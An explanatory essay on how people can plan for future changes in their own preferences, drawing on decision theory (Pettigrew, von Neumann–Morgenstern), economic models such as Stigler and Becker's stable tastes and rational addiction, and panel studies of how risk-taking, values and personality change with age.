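# Planning for changes in one's own preferences

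## What a preference is and what it is for one to change

Many plans take effect years after a person makes them, when the person may want different things. Decision theorists, who study how an agent should choose given its beliefs and wants, disagree about whether such a plan should serve the wants the person has when making it, the wants they have when it takes effect, or some mixture of the two. Economists have modeled the problem since the 1950s, and psychologists have tested how well people predict their own later tastes.

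A 30-year-old saver has to choose between two pension plans. One pays a lump sum when she turns 70, and the other pays a steady income from then until she dies. She now prefers the lump sum, because it would buy a boat and a year at sea. She suspects that at 70 she will care much less about the boat and more about the heating bill, but she cannot switch plans later. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) gives two odder examples. Erik can pay an extra £50 this month and get a free trip to a theme park full of violent rides when he is ninety. Fernando can irrevocably sign away 10% of his pension payments to effective charities, though he knows that once he retires he will want his children to have the money.

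A preference is an agent's ranking of one option over another at a given time. Economists have often used the word as shorthand for behaviour, so that "she prefers the lump sum" means only that she never takes the income when she could have the lump sum. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, instead take preferences to be mental states that cause choices, arguing that a redescription of behaviour cannot explain it. Their view suits this subject better, because people who ask whether a preference has changed usually want to know why the choice changed.

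A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for the outcomes the agent prefers. When the outcome is uncertain, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The sum is the option's expected utility. The standard rule, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is to pick the option with the highest expected utility, or any of the best if several tie. With invented numbers, the saver's choice at 30 looks like this:

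| Plan | Lives to 85 (probability 0.6) | Dies before 85 (probability 0.4) | Expected utility at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lump sum at 70 | 4 | 10 | 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4 |
| Income for life | 7 | 3 | 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 3 = 5.4 |

The lump sum has the higher total, but the sizes of the numbers mean less than they seem to. Doubling every utility and adding 1 changes the totals to 13.8 and 11.8 but doesn't change the choice, so both sets of numbers represent the same preferences equally well. Pettigrew compares this with temperature, where 20°C looks like twice 10°C, but the same two readings in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

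### Derived and fundamental preferences

The saver's preference between the plans can change because a probability changes or because a utility does. Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate the first case with two lottery tickets. A person offered one of the two does not mind which, but then learns that the left-hand ticket has the winning number and wants that one. The person wanted a winning ticket all along. The preference for the left-hand ticket is a derived preference, which changes with information because it rests on both a more basic preference and a belief.

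The same thing can happen to the saver. If a medical test raises her chance of reaching 85 from 0.6 to 0.8, the expected utility of the lump sum drops to 5.2 and that of the income rises to 6.2. She now prefers the income, though none of the utilities in the table has changed.

A preference is fundamental if it does not rest on another preference together with a belief. Suppose there is no medical test and the probability stays at 0.6, but at 70 the saver assigns utilities of 1 and 8 to the lump sum and 9 and 4 to the income. Her expected utility is then 3.8 for the lump sum and 7.0 for the income. If the new utilities do not derive from a more basic preference, a fundamental preference has changed.

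That "if" can be hard to check. Perhaps she wanted security at both ages but didn't know at 30 what a cold winter on a small budget is like. The philosopher Richard Bradley goes further and doubts that any preference is fundamental, since even preferring chocolate to strawberry ice cream depends on what one believes about the circumstances. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that if every preference rested on another, a person would need either infinitely many preferences, which no brain can store, or circular reasons for them. They add that people who explain their tastes do eventually reach a preference they can't justify by another. Someone who prefers the smell of old books to an expensive perfume may know what caused the preference (happy childhood reading, say) but have no further preference that justifies it. The reply makes it likely that some preferences are fundamental at any given time,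 but it doesn't show which ones. These may differ even between people who agree on everything. Two believers may both want to do good and to obey God, but differ in which they want for the sake of the other.

News can also set off a preference change that is not derived. Strohmaier and Messerli describe an outgoing person who reads a letter about the death of someone they love and loses all taste for company. The letter changes the person, though it contains no fact that makes parties a worse means to some other end.

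The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences gives four arguments that fundamental preferences change. Models with changing preferences, such as models of habit and of parental influence, have explained a good deal of behaviour. Behaviour shifts with blood sugar, hormones and age. Most people can remember their own tastes changing. And ideas such as self-restraint or the refinement of taste make little sense if tastes never change. None of these arguments is decisive alone. Memory is probably the weakest evidence, because acquiring a new taste and discovering an old one may feel much the same. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable tastes, combined with changing prices and incomes, could explain even addiction and fashion.

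### A function for a date and a function for a life

Numbers can represent preferences in this way only if the preferences are orderly. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that four conditions, or axioms, are enough:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two gambles, if only to find them equally good.
- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if she ranks B between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
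- Independence: mixing the same chance of some third thing into two gambles does not alter how she ranks them.

Critics have attacked the last two in particular. An essay on the web forum LessWrong, *VNM expected utility theory*, gives an awkward case for each. Continuity implies that anyone who prefers green socks to red must be willing to give up some tiny chance of immortality to get the green pair. Independence implies that a parent who does not mind whether the son or the daughter gets a free car must be equally content to toss a coin for it, even if the coin toss seems fairer.

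More importantly for this report, all four axioms concern a single ranking that the agent holds at a single moment. The same is true of Leonard Savage's later theorem, which constructs the agent's probabilities from her preferences, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern took them as given.

People in online discussions often argue that a utility function, by definition, cannot change. On their view, someone who seems to acquire a new want has only learned more about the utility function they already had, and anyone who speaks of a changing utility function is misusing a term defined by the axioms of utility theory.

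The axioms do not support this, because they yield one function for the saver at 30 and another at 70. She would contradict herself only if she ranked the lump sum both above and below the income at the same moment, and she never does. Similarly, a person whose probability of rain goes from 0.2 in the morning to 0.9 at noon had a valid probability both times.

A better version of the view has the utility function range over whole lives. The theorem leaves open what the options are, as the blogger niplav remarks in passing, so they can be entire biographies with a date on every event. Such a function can account for changing tastes. For example, it can score each year of a life by how well that year suits the tastes the person has then, and add up the scores. A life with the boat at 35 and the steady income at 70 then beats a life with the two swapped, and the scoring rule stays fixed while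 the tastes change. People who insist that utility functions are static may well have something like this in mind.

But the saver can rank whole lives at 30 and again at 70, and the two rankings may differ. If at 30 she thinks the best life ends at sea, and at 70 she thinks it ends near her grandchildren, she has had two functions over whole lives, one at each age. No definition rules that out. It is also hard to believe that she was discovering her real function all along, since she would then have had a view about pensions as an infant.

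One can still argue that a rational agent ought to keep one ranking of lives. An agent that changes its ranking might, for example, accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off for certain. *There are no coherence theorems* rightly distinguishes this kind of argument, called a money-pump argument, from a theorem, because money-pump arguments need substantive assumptions about how agents choose, and those assumptions may be false.

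### New circumstances, accepted changes and reversals

An agent holds a preference at one time, and what it is about may happen at another. At 30, the saver has preferences about what happens at 30 and at 70. To see whether her younger and older preferences conflict, one has to compare how she ranks the same options for the same date at each age.

Sometimes a person's choices change only because her circumstances do, and the same utility function accounts for her choices before and after. Pettigrew imagines a week in which £10 is worth more than $10 on Monday and less by Friday. Someone who asks for pounds on Monday and dollars on Friday has wanted purchasing power all week. A woman who trades a house with several floors for a ground-floor flat when her knees fail may likewise have wanted, at both ages, to move around her home easily.

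An agent can also accept a change in her tastes beforehand. The saver finds quiet evenings dull at 30 but expects to enjoy them at 70, and she already wants her seventies to contain plenty of them. She ranks what happens at 70 the same way at both ages, so she can plan without conflict between her present and future preferences. Erik is in this position if he cares now about whether he will enjoy the rides at ninety. Pettigrew would instead say that Erik values bodily pleasure throughout and only the source of the pleasure changes, which makes his case like that of the pounds and dollars. The difference hardly matters for planning, because on either description Erik has reason today to turn the ticket down.

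A reversal is a change in how the agent ranks the same options at the same later date. Fernando wants his retirement money to go to charity, but once retired he will want the same money, in the same years, to go to his children. The saver's table also shows a reversal, since she ranks the two plans for her old age one way at 30 and the other way at 70. A reversal can happen without any change in taste for the goods themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who would take one apple today over two tomorrow, but two apples in 51 days over one in 50. If that person still prefers one apple today to two tomorrow when day 50 arrives, the ranking flips. This pattern comes from discounting, the practice of giving less weight to what happens later.

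*Delayed Gratification vs. a Time-Dependent Utility Function*, a LessWrong discussion, includes an extreme example of a reversal. One commenter imagines that an intruder will creep in tonight and rewire the reader's brain so that the reader wants to commit mass murder. Nobody would buy knives now to help their future self kill. The commenter concludes that what counts is what a person cares about now, and that satisfying later desires matters only if it is one of those things. The example shows that a planner need not serve every preference they will ever have. It shows less about Fernando's case, because there are reasons against murder that don't depend on whose preferences come first, whereas there is nothing wrong with leaving money to one's children.

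Writers on reversals often treat a person at a later time as a separate chooser, a "later self" with the preferences held then. Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a blog post with the same title as his book, describes himself as a kind of corporate entity made up of selves with different values. This is a device for stating the problem, and it requires no theory of personal identity. The problem exists without the device. Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, points out that a person's idea of the good at one time may clash sharply with their idea of it at another, and that judging how well a whole life goes seems to require a single idea of the good.

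The philosopher Sarah Moss raised the objection to Pettigrew that the saver's utilities at 30 already include whatever weight she now gives to her wishes at 70, so she should just maximise them. He answers by separating local utilities, which record what a person values at one time, from the global utilities that the person should use to decide. The saver's liking for the sea at 30 is local, and he treats how far it should govern a choice about her seventies as a further question.

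### Forecasts for a group and for one person

Pettigrew (2021) observes in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that changes in values can be gradual or abrupt, lasting or brief, and can come from outside a person or from within. A planner can foresee only some of them. In an example from the *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, a job with constant travel may seem like luck at 20 and a burden at 40. A careers adviser could predict that shift with some confidence.

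However, the adviser would be relying on how a group tends to change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the links between age or hormones and behaviour as "not deterministic", and people often resist the change. Pettigrew, for example, spent over a decade unable to decide whether to adopt a child. He had seen some friends become parents and come to value time with their child above time with their friends, but from this he could conclude only that his own values would possibly, perhaps even probably, change in the same way.

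Suppose 7 savers in 10 come to rank the pensions as the saver above does at 70, and the other 3 keep the ranking they had when young. A fund with 10,000 members can plan for about 7,000 who will want the income, but any one member has only a 0.7 probability of being among them. A participant in the LessWrong discussion suggests treating later utility functions like any other uncertainty, by giving each one a probability and maximising the average. For the saver, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on the expected utilities above give 4.58 for the lump sum and 6.52 for the income, so she should take the income.

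Multiplying her utilities at 30 by ten doesn't change what she prefers at 30, but the lump sum now scores higher, 21.86 to 21.1. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem fixes each function only up to a multiple and a constant, so it provides no way to convert a unit of utility at 30 into units at 70. *VNM expected utility theory* cautions that these utilities are not meant to be added across different people, and the same caution applies to one person at two ages. Even with a perfect forecast, the saver would have to find a way to compare the two scales or leave one out.

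## Apparent changes that one fixed utility function can explain

A planner has to reconcile two utility scales only if she has two utility functions, and one fixed function can explain many changes in what people choose.

Money is the simplest case. Suppose a woman's utility from wealth is its natural logarithm, u(w) = ln w. An extra 1,000 adds about 0.049 when she has 20,000 and about 0.005 when she has 200,000. The same sum matters about a tenth as much to her once she is rich, but her utility function hasn't changed. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility: each further unit of money adds less utility than the one before. The ratio between the two gains is the same on any utility scale because both come from one function.

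Her behaviour changes too. If a weekend shift pays 1,000 and losing the weekend lowers her utility by 0.01, she takes the shift until her wealth reaches about 99,500 and turns it down above that. A colleague who saw only the refused shifts might think she had become lazy. She also becomes more willing to take small bets. To accept a coin toss that might lose her 1,000, she needs a possible gain of about 1,053 when she has 20,000, but only about 1,005 when she has 200,000.

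### Incomes and needs that vary by date

The same curve can explain why someone borrows at one age and saves at another. Say the woman expects to earn 20,000 a year early in her career, 80,000 a year in the middle and 20,000 a year in retirement. The three stages are equally long, there is no interest, and she wants the highest total of ln(spending) over the three. Her best plan is to spend 40,000 a year throughout. She borrows 20,000 a year when young, repays 20,000 and saves 20,000 a year in mid-career, and spends the savings in retirement. At 25 she would have agreed to all of this, even though she looks reckless, then thrifty, then reckless again.

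Giving can change in a similar way. Suppose she lives on each year's income and every 1,000 she gives to charity adds 0.01 to her utility, whatever her age. On 20,000 a year she gives nothing, because spending 1,000 less on herself would lower her utility by about 0.05. On 200,000 a year she gives away 100,000, because once she has spent 100,000 on herself, another 1,000 would add less than 0.01. The weight she puts on charity is the same at both incomes, though the change in her giving might look like a moral conversion. Fernando's case is different, because he disagrees with his retired self about the same money in the same years.

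Needs can also vary by date. A father has 90 (in thousands) to spend over two periods, and his twins will start university in the second. He maximises θ₁ ln c₁ + θ₂ ln c₂ subject to c₁ + c₂ = 90, where c is his spending in a period and θ is the weight of that period's needs, with θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 2. Under the best plan, the last unit spent is worth the same in both periods, since otherwise he could gain by moving money between them. This means that 1/c₁ = 2/c₂, so he spends 30 in the first period and 60 in the second.

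With only two periods he has no chance to abandon the plan, because in the second he just spends what is left. With three periods, weights of 1, 2 and 3, and a budget of 120, the best plan is to spend 20, 40 and 60. When the second period arrives he has 100 left and divides it in the ratio 2 to 3, which again gives 40 and 60. He keeps to the plan because each weight belongs to a date, and he applies the same weights whether he is looking ahead to the fees or paying them. He would change the plan only if, on reaching the second period, he no longer weighted the last two periods 2 to 3.

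Economists have long used functions of this kind. Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, traces the idea to Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who in 1889 pictured a person as a referee comparing satisfactions at different dates on a single plane. Paul Samuelson's version of 1937 adds up the utility of consumption in each period, after multiplying it by a power of a discount factor δ between 0 and 1:

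U = u(c₁) + δu(c₂) + δ²u(c₃) + …

Samuelson recognised that this form is restrictive. The utility of each period depends only on what the person consumes in that period, so memories and habits have no effect on it. The father's sum has the same limitation.

### Health and habit

A function over whole lives can avoid that limitation by including a person's health as well as her spending. Suppose a worker has 90 to spend over two periods and an even chance of being ill in the second. Spending in a healthy period has a weight of 1. If illness lowers the weight to 0.6, the expected weight for the second period is 0.8, and the best split is 50 now and 40 later. If illness raises the weight to 2, the expected weight is 1.5, and the best split is 36 now and 54 later.

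It isn't obvious whether illness makes money more or less useful. Someone who is ill gets less out of restaurants and foreign holidays, but more out of taxis, a cleaner and a warm house. An economist could follow richer and poorer people as they fall ill and check whether the gap in their reported well-being narrows. A narrower gap would suggest that money does less for people who are ill. The inference is shaky, though, because richer people may get better treatment, which would keep the gap wide. Illness may also change how people use a happiness scale.

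When a worker falls ill and chooses a taxi over a holiday, one fixed utility function can explain the choice, because it can rank the same options differently depending on the worker's health. The same is true of a woman who moves to a ground-floor flat when her knees fail.

When people form habits, their utility depends on past spending as well as present spending. Suppose a man's utility in year t is ln(cₜ − ½cₜ₋₁), where cₜ is his spending that year, so he judges it against half of what he spent the year before. If he spent 20 last year and spends 40 this year, his utility is ln 30. If he spends 40 again next year, it falls to ln 20 because he is used to spending that much.

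Suppose this man has 90 to spend over two periods and starts with no habit. Each extra unit he spends in the first period leaves him one and a half units worse off in the second, because he has one unit less to spend and his standard is half a unit higher. Taking this into account, his best plan is to spend 30 and then 60, the same as the father with twins. An economist who saw only those two figures couldn't tell which man had which utility function. But if the second man had spent 20 in the period before, his best plan would be 35 and then 55, whereas the father's past spending doesn't affect his plan. So the economist needs to compare people with different pasts to tell the two explanations apart.

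Shefrin treats habituation as one way that utility functions change. This is fair if "utility function" means the function for a single year, which depends on the year before, but the function over the whole sequence of years stays fixed. A man who overlooks his own habits will spend 45 in each period and be disappointed by the second because he forecast it wrongly, even though his preferences stayed the same throughout.

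### Stigler and Becker's stable tastes

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, took this approach much further. They wanted economists to treat tastes as similar among people as well as stable, and so to explain every change in behaviour by prices or incomes. They acknowledged that nobody could prove this directly, but argued that it leads to better explanations, because an economist who attributes a change in behaviour to a change in taste stops looking for a cause.

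Their main device is to distinguish what people buy from what they want. A household combines goods from the market with its own time and skill to produce "commodities", such as the enjoyment of music, and its utility depends on these commodities. Commodities aren't sold, but each has a shadow price, which is the household's cost of producing one more unit. The shadow price can change even when tastes and shop prices stay the same.

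Alfred Marshall wrote that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. On Stigler and Becker's account, listening builds up a stock of skill, which they call consumption capital. An hour at a concert then yields more appreciation, so the same appreciation takes less time and the listener consumes more of it. The account also implies that young people should put extra time into music, because they are investing in their later enjoyment. This incentive fades near the end of life, and the skill may run down.

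Heroin works the other way round. The commodity is euphoria, and using heroin depletes the capital that produces it. Suppose that each dose at first yields one unit of euphoria and a user takes 10 doses. After a year each dose yields half a unit, so the shadow price of euphoria has doubled. A user whose demand is insensitive to price (inelastic) may cut back only from 10 units to 8, which now takes 16 doses. A user whose demand is sensitive to price may cut back to 4 units, which takes 8 doses. Both get less euphoria than before, but only the first takes more heroin.

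Stigler and Becker conclude that inelastic demand causes harmful addiction, whereas people usually think addiction makes demand inelastic. A tax on a harmfully addictive good should therefore reduce its use only a little and mostly take money from addicts. Stigler and Becker also conclude that a user who correctly foresaw the consequences is better off than if someone had stopped him. That conclusion depends on both his accurate forecast and a single fixed utility function. If his ranking of the drug changed along the way, we would first have to decide which ranking measures how well off he is.

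In fashion, the underlying commodity is social distinction. People gain it by adopting early what others will soon approve of, so they have to keep buying new things even if their taste for distinction never changes. Distinction is also scarce, so when others spend more on it, each person's share falls and they must spend more to restore it. Stigler and Becker infer that fashion should matter more in rich countries than in poor ones. They also expect it to concentrate on visible goods that wear out fairly quickly, which fits clothes better than houses or car pistons.

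They treat custom in a similar way. When the world changes permanently, older people usually change their behaviour less than the young. The two groups could have identical preferences and still respond differently, because older people have more skill invested in the old conditions and fewer years in which to profit from learning new skills. Observers tend to say instead that the old are set in their ways. A planner therefore can't conclude from a difference between age groups alone that what people want changes with age.

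Fashion is probably the more persuasive of the two famous cases, because people clearly want distinction and the account explains where fashions appear. Stigler and Becker called their remarks on it tentative. Their claim that people have similar tastes looks weaker. At the end of the article they say they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart, which is the sort of difference people usually put down to taste.

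### Rational addiction

Becker's *Accounting for Tastes* later described two such stocks, a personal one built from a person's past experiences and a social one built from the influence of others. In the theory of rational addiction, which he and Kevin Murphy published in 1988, the personal stock enters the utility function directly, as u(c, S). For a smoker, c is how much she smokes this year and S is the stock built up by her past smoking. Some of the stock wears off each year, and this year's smoking adds to it. A larger stock makes her worse off overall but makes one more cigarette worth more to her. The function never changes, and she considers the effect on S whenever she decides whether to smoke.

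She should therefore react to future prices. Suppose that smoking this year is worth 6 to her, net of what it costs, and that satisfying the extra craving will cost her 4 next year, so she smokes. If the government then announces a tax that will raise next year's cost to 7, she stops now, even though today's price is the same. A smoker who ignored the future would keep smoking until the tax took effect.

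This makes announced price rises the natural test of the theory, but the results are hard to interpret. Economists rarely know what prices smokers expect, and using the actual later price instead assumes that smokers foresaw it. Sales figures also mislead, because a smoker who stocks up before a tax buys more cigarettes in months when she may be smoking fewer. A link between this year's consumption and next year's doesn't show much either, because consumption of almost anything changes slowly, and even milk might look addictive by that standard.

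Even clear evidence that smokers cut down before next year's tax increase would not settle whether their preferences reverse, because people whose preferences reverse can still look ahead. A smoker may plan to quit next January, expect to break that plan, and cut down today because she knows the cigarettes she will keep buying are about to cost more.

### The replies

*Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley 2009) distinguishes three ways to explain a change in preference. The first allows only the person's information to change, the second also allows her prior beliefs to change, and the third adds changes in her fundamental desires. Someone who holds tastes fixed can use only the first two. Bradley objects that the changes in belief they must then assume may be as ad hoc as the changes in taste they want to avoid, and no better supported by evidence.

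The objection has some force against the heroin case. Nobody observes euphoric capital directly, and an economist who infers it from rising heroin use can't use it as independent evidence of why use rose. Stigler and Becker have a partial answer. Economists can separately estimate how sensitive users are to price, using their response to price changes, and check whether the addictions with inelastic demand are the harmful ones. But a drug that altered users' tastes could also make them less sensitive to price, so the check would not rule out a change in taste.

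Strohmaier and Messerli object on biological grounds. Heroin disrupts the nervous system, and if preferences are states of that system, it would be surprising for all the fundamental ones to stay the same. They make the same argument about growing up and pregnancy. They add that a model in which preferences can change includes the fixed-preference model as a special case, so Stigler and Becker can claim that their model is simpler but not that it is more general. Still, they recommend looking for an explanation like Stigler and Becker's first, because a theorist who attributes every new fashion to a new taste would never notice the role of social distinction.

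*A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (Dietrich and List, 2011) collects cases of preference change that new information does not seem to explain. A businessman survives a plane crash and devotes his life to charity. Someone with racist preferences gives them up after making friends with a new neighbour. A poor person becomes rich and stops caring about the features of things that matter to the poor, while remembering every fact about poverty. This last case resembles the woman with the logarithmic function, but she cares less about 1,000 only because she has more money, and would care about it as much as before if she lost all her money. Dietrich and List mean someone who no longer gives certain considerations any weight.

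*Where do preferences come from* (Dietrich and List, 2010) models an agent whose preferences can change while her ranking of combinations of properties stays fixed. Her preferences change when different properties become salient, meaning that those properties start to motivate her. Suppose she is choosing between cakes, and she ranks "sweet and healthy" above "healthy", "healthy" above "sweet", and "sweet" above a cake with neither property. When only sweetness is salient, she chooses an unhealthy sweet cake over a healthy one that isn't sweet. When health is salient too, she chooses the healthy one, although she has learned nothing new about either cake.

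To redescribe this change as a response to new information, one would have to describe the cakes in finer detail, so that she wants some underlying benefit and changes only her estimate of which cake provides it. Dietrich and List give two formal reasons for thinking that this won't work in general. First, under the usual rules for updating on evidence, she must already have given some probability to every outcome that later matters, so she can't have been unaware of any of them. Second, an agent whose preferences change only with information always sticks to her plans unless she learns something, and some people plainly don't. They add that keeping the preferences fixed requires the agent to have beliefs and preferences about far more alternatives than a real person is likely to have in mind.

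The salience model is open to a similar complaint, since a theorist who can declare any property salient at any moment can explain any choice. Dietrich and List reply that the model becomes testable once one adds a hypothesis about which situations make which properties salient, or about how many can be salient together. If at most three can be salient, for instance, an agent can sort the options into no more than eight levels of preference. That is a fair reply, but Stigler and Becker could say the same of their stocks and shadow prices, since both frameworks make predictions only with such added hypotheses.

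### When the two kinds of model predict different behaviour

Some of this disagreement makes no difference to what anyone does. One can describe the father with the three-period budget either as having one function with weights of 1, 2 and 3, or as three successive selves with growing appetites, each of whom wants the later ones to satisfy theirs. On both descriptions he spends 20, 40 and 60 and would pay nothing to restrict his later choices, so his spending gives no reason to choose between them.

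Suppose instead that he weights the last two periods equally when the second period comes. He then divides the remaining 100 into 50 and 50, although nothing unexpected has happened. By his original weights, this is worse than 40 and 60. If he foresees this, he would give up almost 2 of the 100 at the start to lock in the original split. A man with the fixed function would give up nothing to do so, because he expects to choose 40 and 60 anyway.

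Stigler and Becker hardly discuss this kind of behaviour. They mention the common claim that people undervalue their future wants, and reply that they know of no significant behaviour it explains. But Shefrin recounts that Robert Strotz had already pointed in 1956 to people who joined Christmas savings clubs despite the low interest. Their choice is hard to explain if they trusted themselves to save without the club.

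Dietrich and List describe a man fighting an alcohol addiction who stays out of a bar because he predicts that the wine will tempt him once he is inside. This is weaker evidence of a change in preferences than it looks, because a fixed utility function could include the unpleasantness of sitting near wine and resisting it, and a man with that function would also avoid the bar.

A better test is to ask him in the morning what the barman should do if he ends up in the bar. If he has one fixed utility function and learns nothing new during the day, he will still agree with his instruction when he gets there. If he tells the barman to refuse him but in the evening offers a large tip for a glass of wine, his preferences have reversed, like those of the economist Peter Hammond's potential addict, who wants to try a drug and stop but will want to continue once he has started. Adding his past drinking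 or the smell of the wine to the function would not explain the reversal, because he could take both into account when he gave the instruction.

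## How preferences shift with age

The 30-year-old saver can look at how other people's preferences changed between 30 and 70 to help predict her own. The best evidence comes from panel studies, in which the same people answer the same questions every year or two.

Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Attitudes Across the Life Course*, used two panels to study willingness to take risks. In the Netherlands, between 1993 and 2011, people rated how far they agreed with six statements about investing, such as that they would borrow money for an investment they thought profitable. In Germany, between 2004 and 2011, people rated from 0 to 10 how willing they generally were to take risks. The panels supplied about 35,000 and 121,000 sets of answers. In both countries, willingness to take risks fell by about 0.023 standard deviations with each year of age until about 65, and more slowly after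 that. (A standard deviation, or SD, measures how widely people's answers spread. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of people lie within one SD of the average.)

Willingness to take risks falls by 0.023 standard deviations a year, which is too small to notice, but over ten years this adds up to about half the average difference between men and women. The effect on behavior looks smaller. Dohmen and colleagues calculate that a population ten years older would invest about 2.5% less in stocks and have about 6% less self-employment.

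Neither panel followed anyone from age 30 to age 70. The average Dutch participant stayed in the panel for 3.3 years, so the researchers had to build the curve from short periods of data on many different people, and the people at its two ends belonged to different generations.

### Age, birth year and calendar year

When 60-year-olds take fewer risks than 30-year-olds, the cause may be age, or it may be that the older group grew up in harder times. Dohmen and colleagues cite evidence that people who experienced the Great Depression are less willing to take financial risks than people who did not. A financial crisis can also make people of all ages more cautious in the same year.

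If each of these influences follows a straight line, no calculation can separate them. The top row below shows results from the simplest version of the Dutch model, which assumes that the calendar year has no effect of its own. The other two rows are calculated from the top one and fit the answers equally well. All figures are in standard deviations.

| What changes willingness to take risks | Each year of age | Each later year of birth | Each calendar year |
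|---|---|---|---|
| Age and birth year | −0.024 | −0.014 | 0 |
| Age and calendar year | −0.010 | 0 | −0.014 |
| Birth year and calendar year | 0 | +0.010 | −0.024 |

In every row, a person's willingness to take risks falls by 0.24 SD over ten years, and in any given year a 50-year-old is 0.10 SD below a 40-year-old. But the saver's forecast differs greatly from row to row. If ageing causes the whole fall, she will be almost 1 SD more cautious at 70 than at 30. If the calendar year causes it, and the trend of those two decades has since stopped, she may not change at all.

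Following the same people over time separates the effect of age from that of birth year, because each person's birth year stays fixed. It doesn't separate age from calendar year, since the two advance together, so researchers need an assumption from outside the data. Dohmen and colleagues assume that calendar years affect risk-taking through economic growth, which rises and falls and so can't be mistaken for a steady effect of age. When the Dutch model includes growth, the estimated effect of age on risk-taking is −0.021. They also find a decline when they replace growth with unemployment or stock market returns. Two other statistical methods give a similar decline in the Netherlands and a smaller one in Germany.

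The assumption would fail if people had steadily become more cautious for some reason unrelated to the economy, because that trend would appear in the model as an effect of ageing. The similar result in two countries, with different questions, makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the German data all come from years that the Dutch data also cover.

### Values

Because of the same difficulty, two research teams drew opposite conclusions from one panel. Both studied basic values as the psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines them. He arranges ten values in a circle, with conflicting values on opposite sides. Openness to change, which includes stimulation, lies opposite conservation, which includes security and conformity. Self-enhancement (power and achievement) lies opposite self-transcendence, which consists of benevolence (kindness to people one knows) and universalism (concern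 for everyone and for nature). Researchers usually measure each value relative to a person's other values, so each is close to a very general preference.

Two studies of the same Dutch panel differ on why young and old people hold different values. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 people from 2008 to 2020 and attributes most of the differences to generation. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) used the answers of 10,860 people up to 2019 and attributes most of the same differences to age.

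Leijen and colleagues disagree with Smallenbroek and Stanciu because the two teams set up their models differently. Leijen and colleagues gave each of four generations its own starting level and measured age only within a generation, so most of the gap between a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old counted as generational. Smallenbroek and Stanciu measured age across the range from 25 to 70 and used ten narrower birth cohorts, so most of the gap counted as age. Both teams found a generational difference in hedonism, the value placed on pleasure and comfort. Millennials rated it higher than older generations did, and their rating did not drop over the 12 years, so this panel offers little support to a careers adviser who expects them to grow out of it.

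The two teams agree more closely on how individuals changed. Smallenbroek and Stanciu found that universalism rose by 0.021 SD a year within the same person, while stimulation and achievement each fell by 0.015 SD. Over 11 years, that adds up to a rise of 0.23 SD in universalism and a fall of 0.17 SD in each of the other two. Benevolence, conformity and self-direction showed no significant average change. Young people changed most in both studies.

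German evidence points partly the same way. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, followed 1,209 peace activists and sympathisers for 18 years and analysed 26 years of answers from 19,566 members of the general population. All the values they measured changed until the age of 40. Self-transcendence and conservation rose with age, while self-enhancement fell. Openness to change fell overall in the general population but followed a curve among the activists. However, nearly all the members of each group were born within about a dozen years of one another, so each group went from youth to middle age during a single period of German history, which began with reunification for the larger group. The study therefore can't show whether another generation would change in the same way.

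### Personality

Personality traits are tendencies to think, feel and behave in certain ways, so they are less direct evidence about preferences than values are. Someone who becomes less extraverted will probably turn down more parties, but a trait score doesn't show what she would rather do. Psychologists usually measure the "Big Five": extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (a tendency to feel negative emotions) and openness to experience.

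*Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) combined eight panels from the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands. The 166,971 participants answered between nine and ten rounds of questions on average, though the length of follow-up varied greatly. The table shows the difference between the averages at ages 15 and 90, with some other characteristics for comparison.

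| Characteristic | Change from age 15 to 90, in SDs |
|---|---|
| Extraversion | −0.78 |
| Openness | −0.54 |
| Neuroticism | −0.40 |
| Agreeableness | +0.22 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.48 |
| Self-esteem | +0.22 |
| Life satisfaction | −0.51 |
| Limitations due to health | +1.99 |

The largest trait change, in extraversion, averages only 0.01 SD a year, less than half the rate for willingness to take risks. Wright and colleagues also add up the sizes of all the yearly rises and falls, which total 1.91 SDs for conscientiousness over the 75 years. That total probably overstates real change, because random errors in the yearly averages add to it instead of cancelling out. Their model treats the effects of birth cohort and calendar year as fluctuations around a curve for age, so a steady historical trend would again look like ageing.

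The direction of change differs between populations. *Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits* describes a meta-analysis of 92 longitudinal studies in which Roberts and colleagues found that conscientiousness and emotional stability increase through midlife. But *Big Five Development From Young Adulthood to Midlife* (Atherton, Sutin and colleagues, 2021) reports small average decreases in all five traits, including conscientiousness, among 1,110 Mexican-origin adults followed for 12 years. Most earlier studies had followed middle-class, well-educated white Americans and western Europeans, so their findings are less reliable for planners from other backgrounds.

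### Patience and sexual desire

The largest study of patience, the willingness to wait for a larger reward, is *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018), which reports a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries. In the survey, patience rises with age in early adulthood and falls later on, though the pattern differs somewhat between countries. Participants answered only once, in the 2012 Gallup World Poll, so the differences between age groups may partly reflect generation rather than age.

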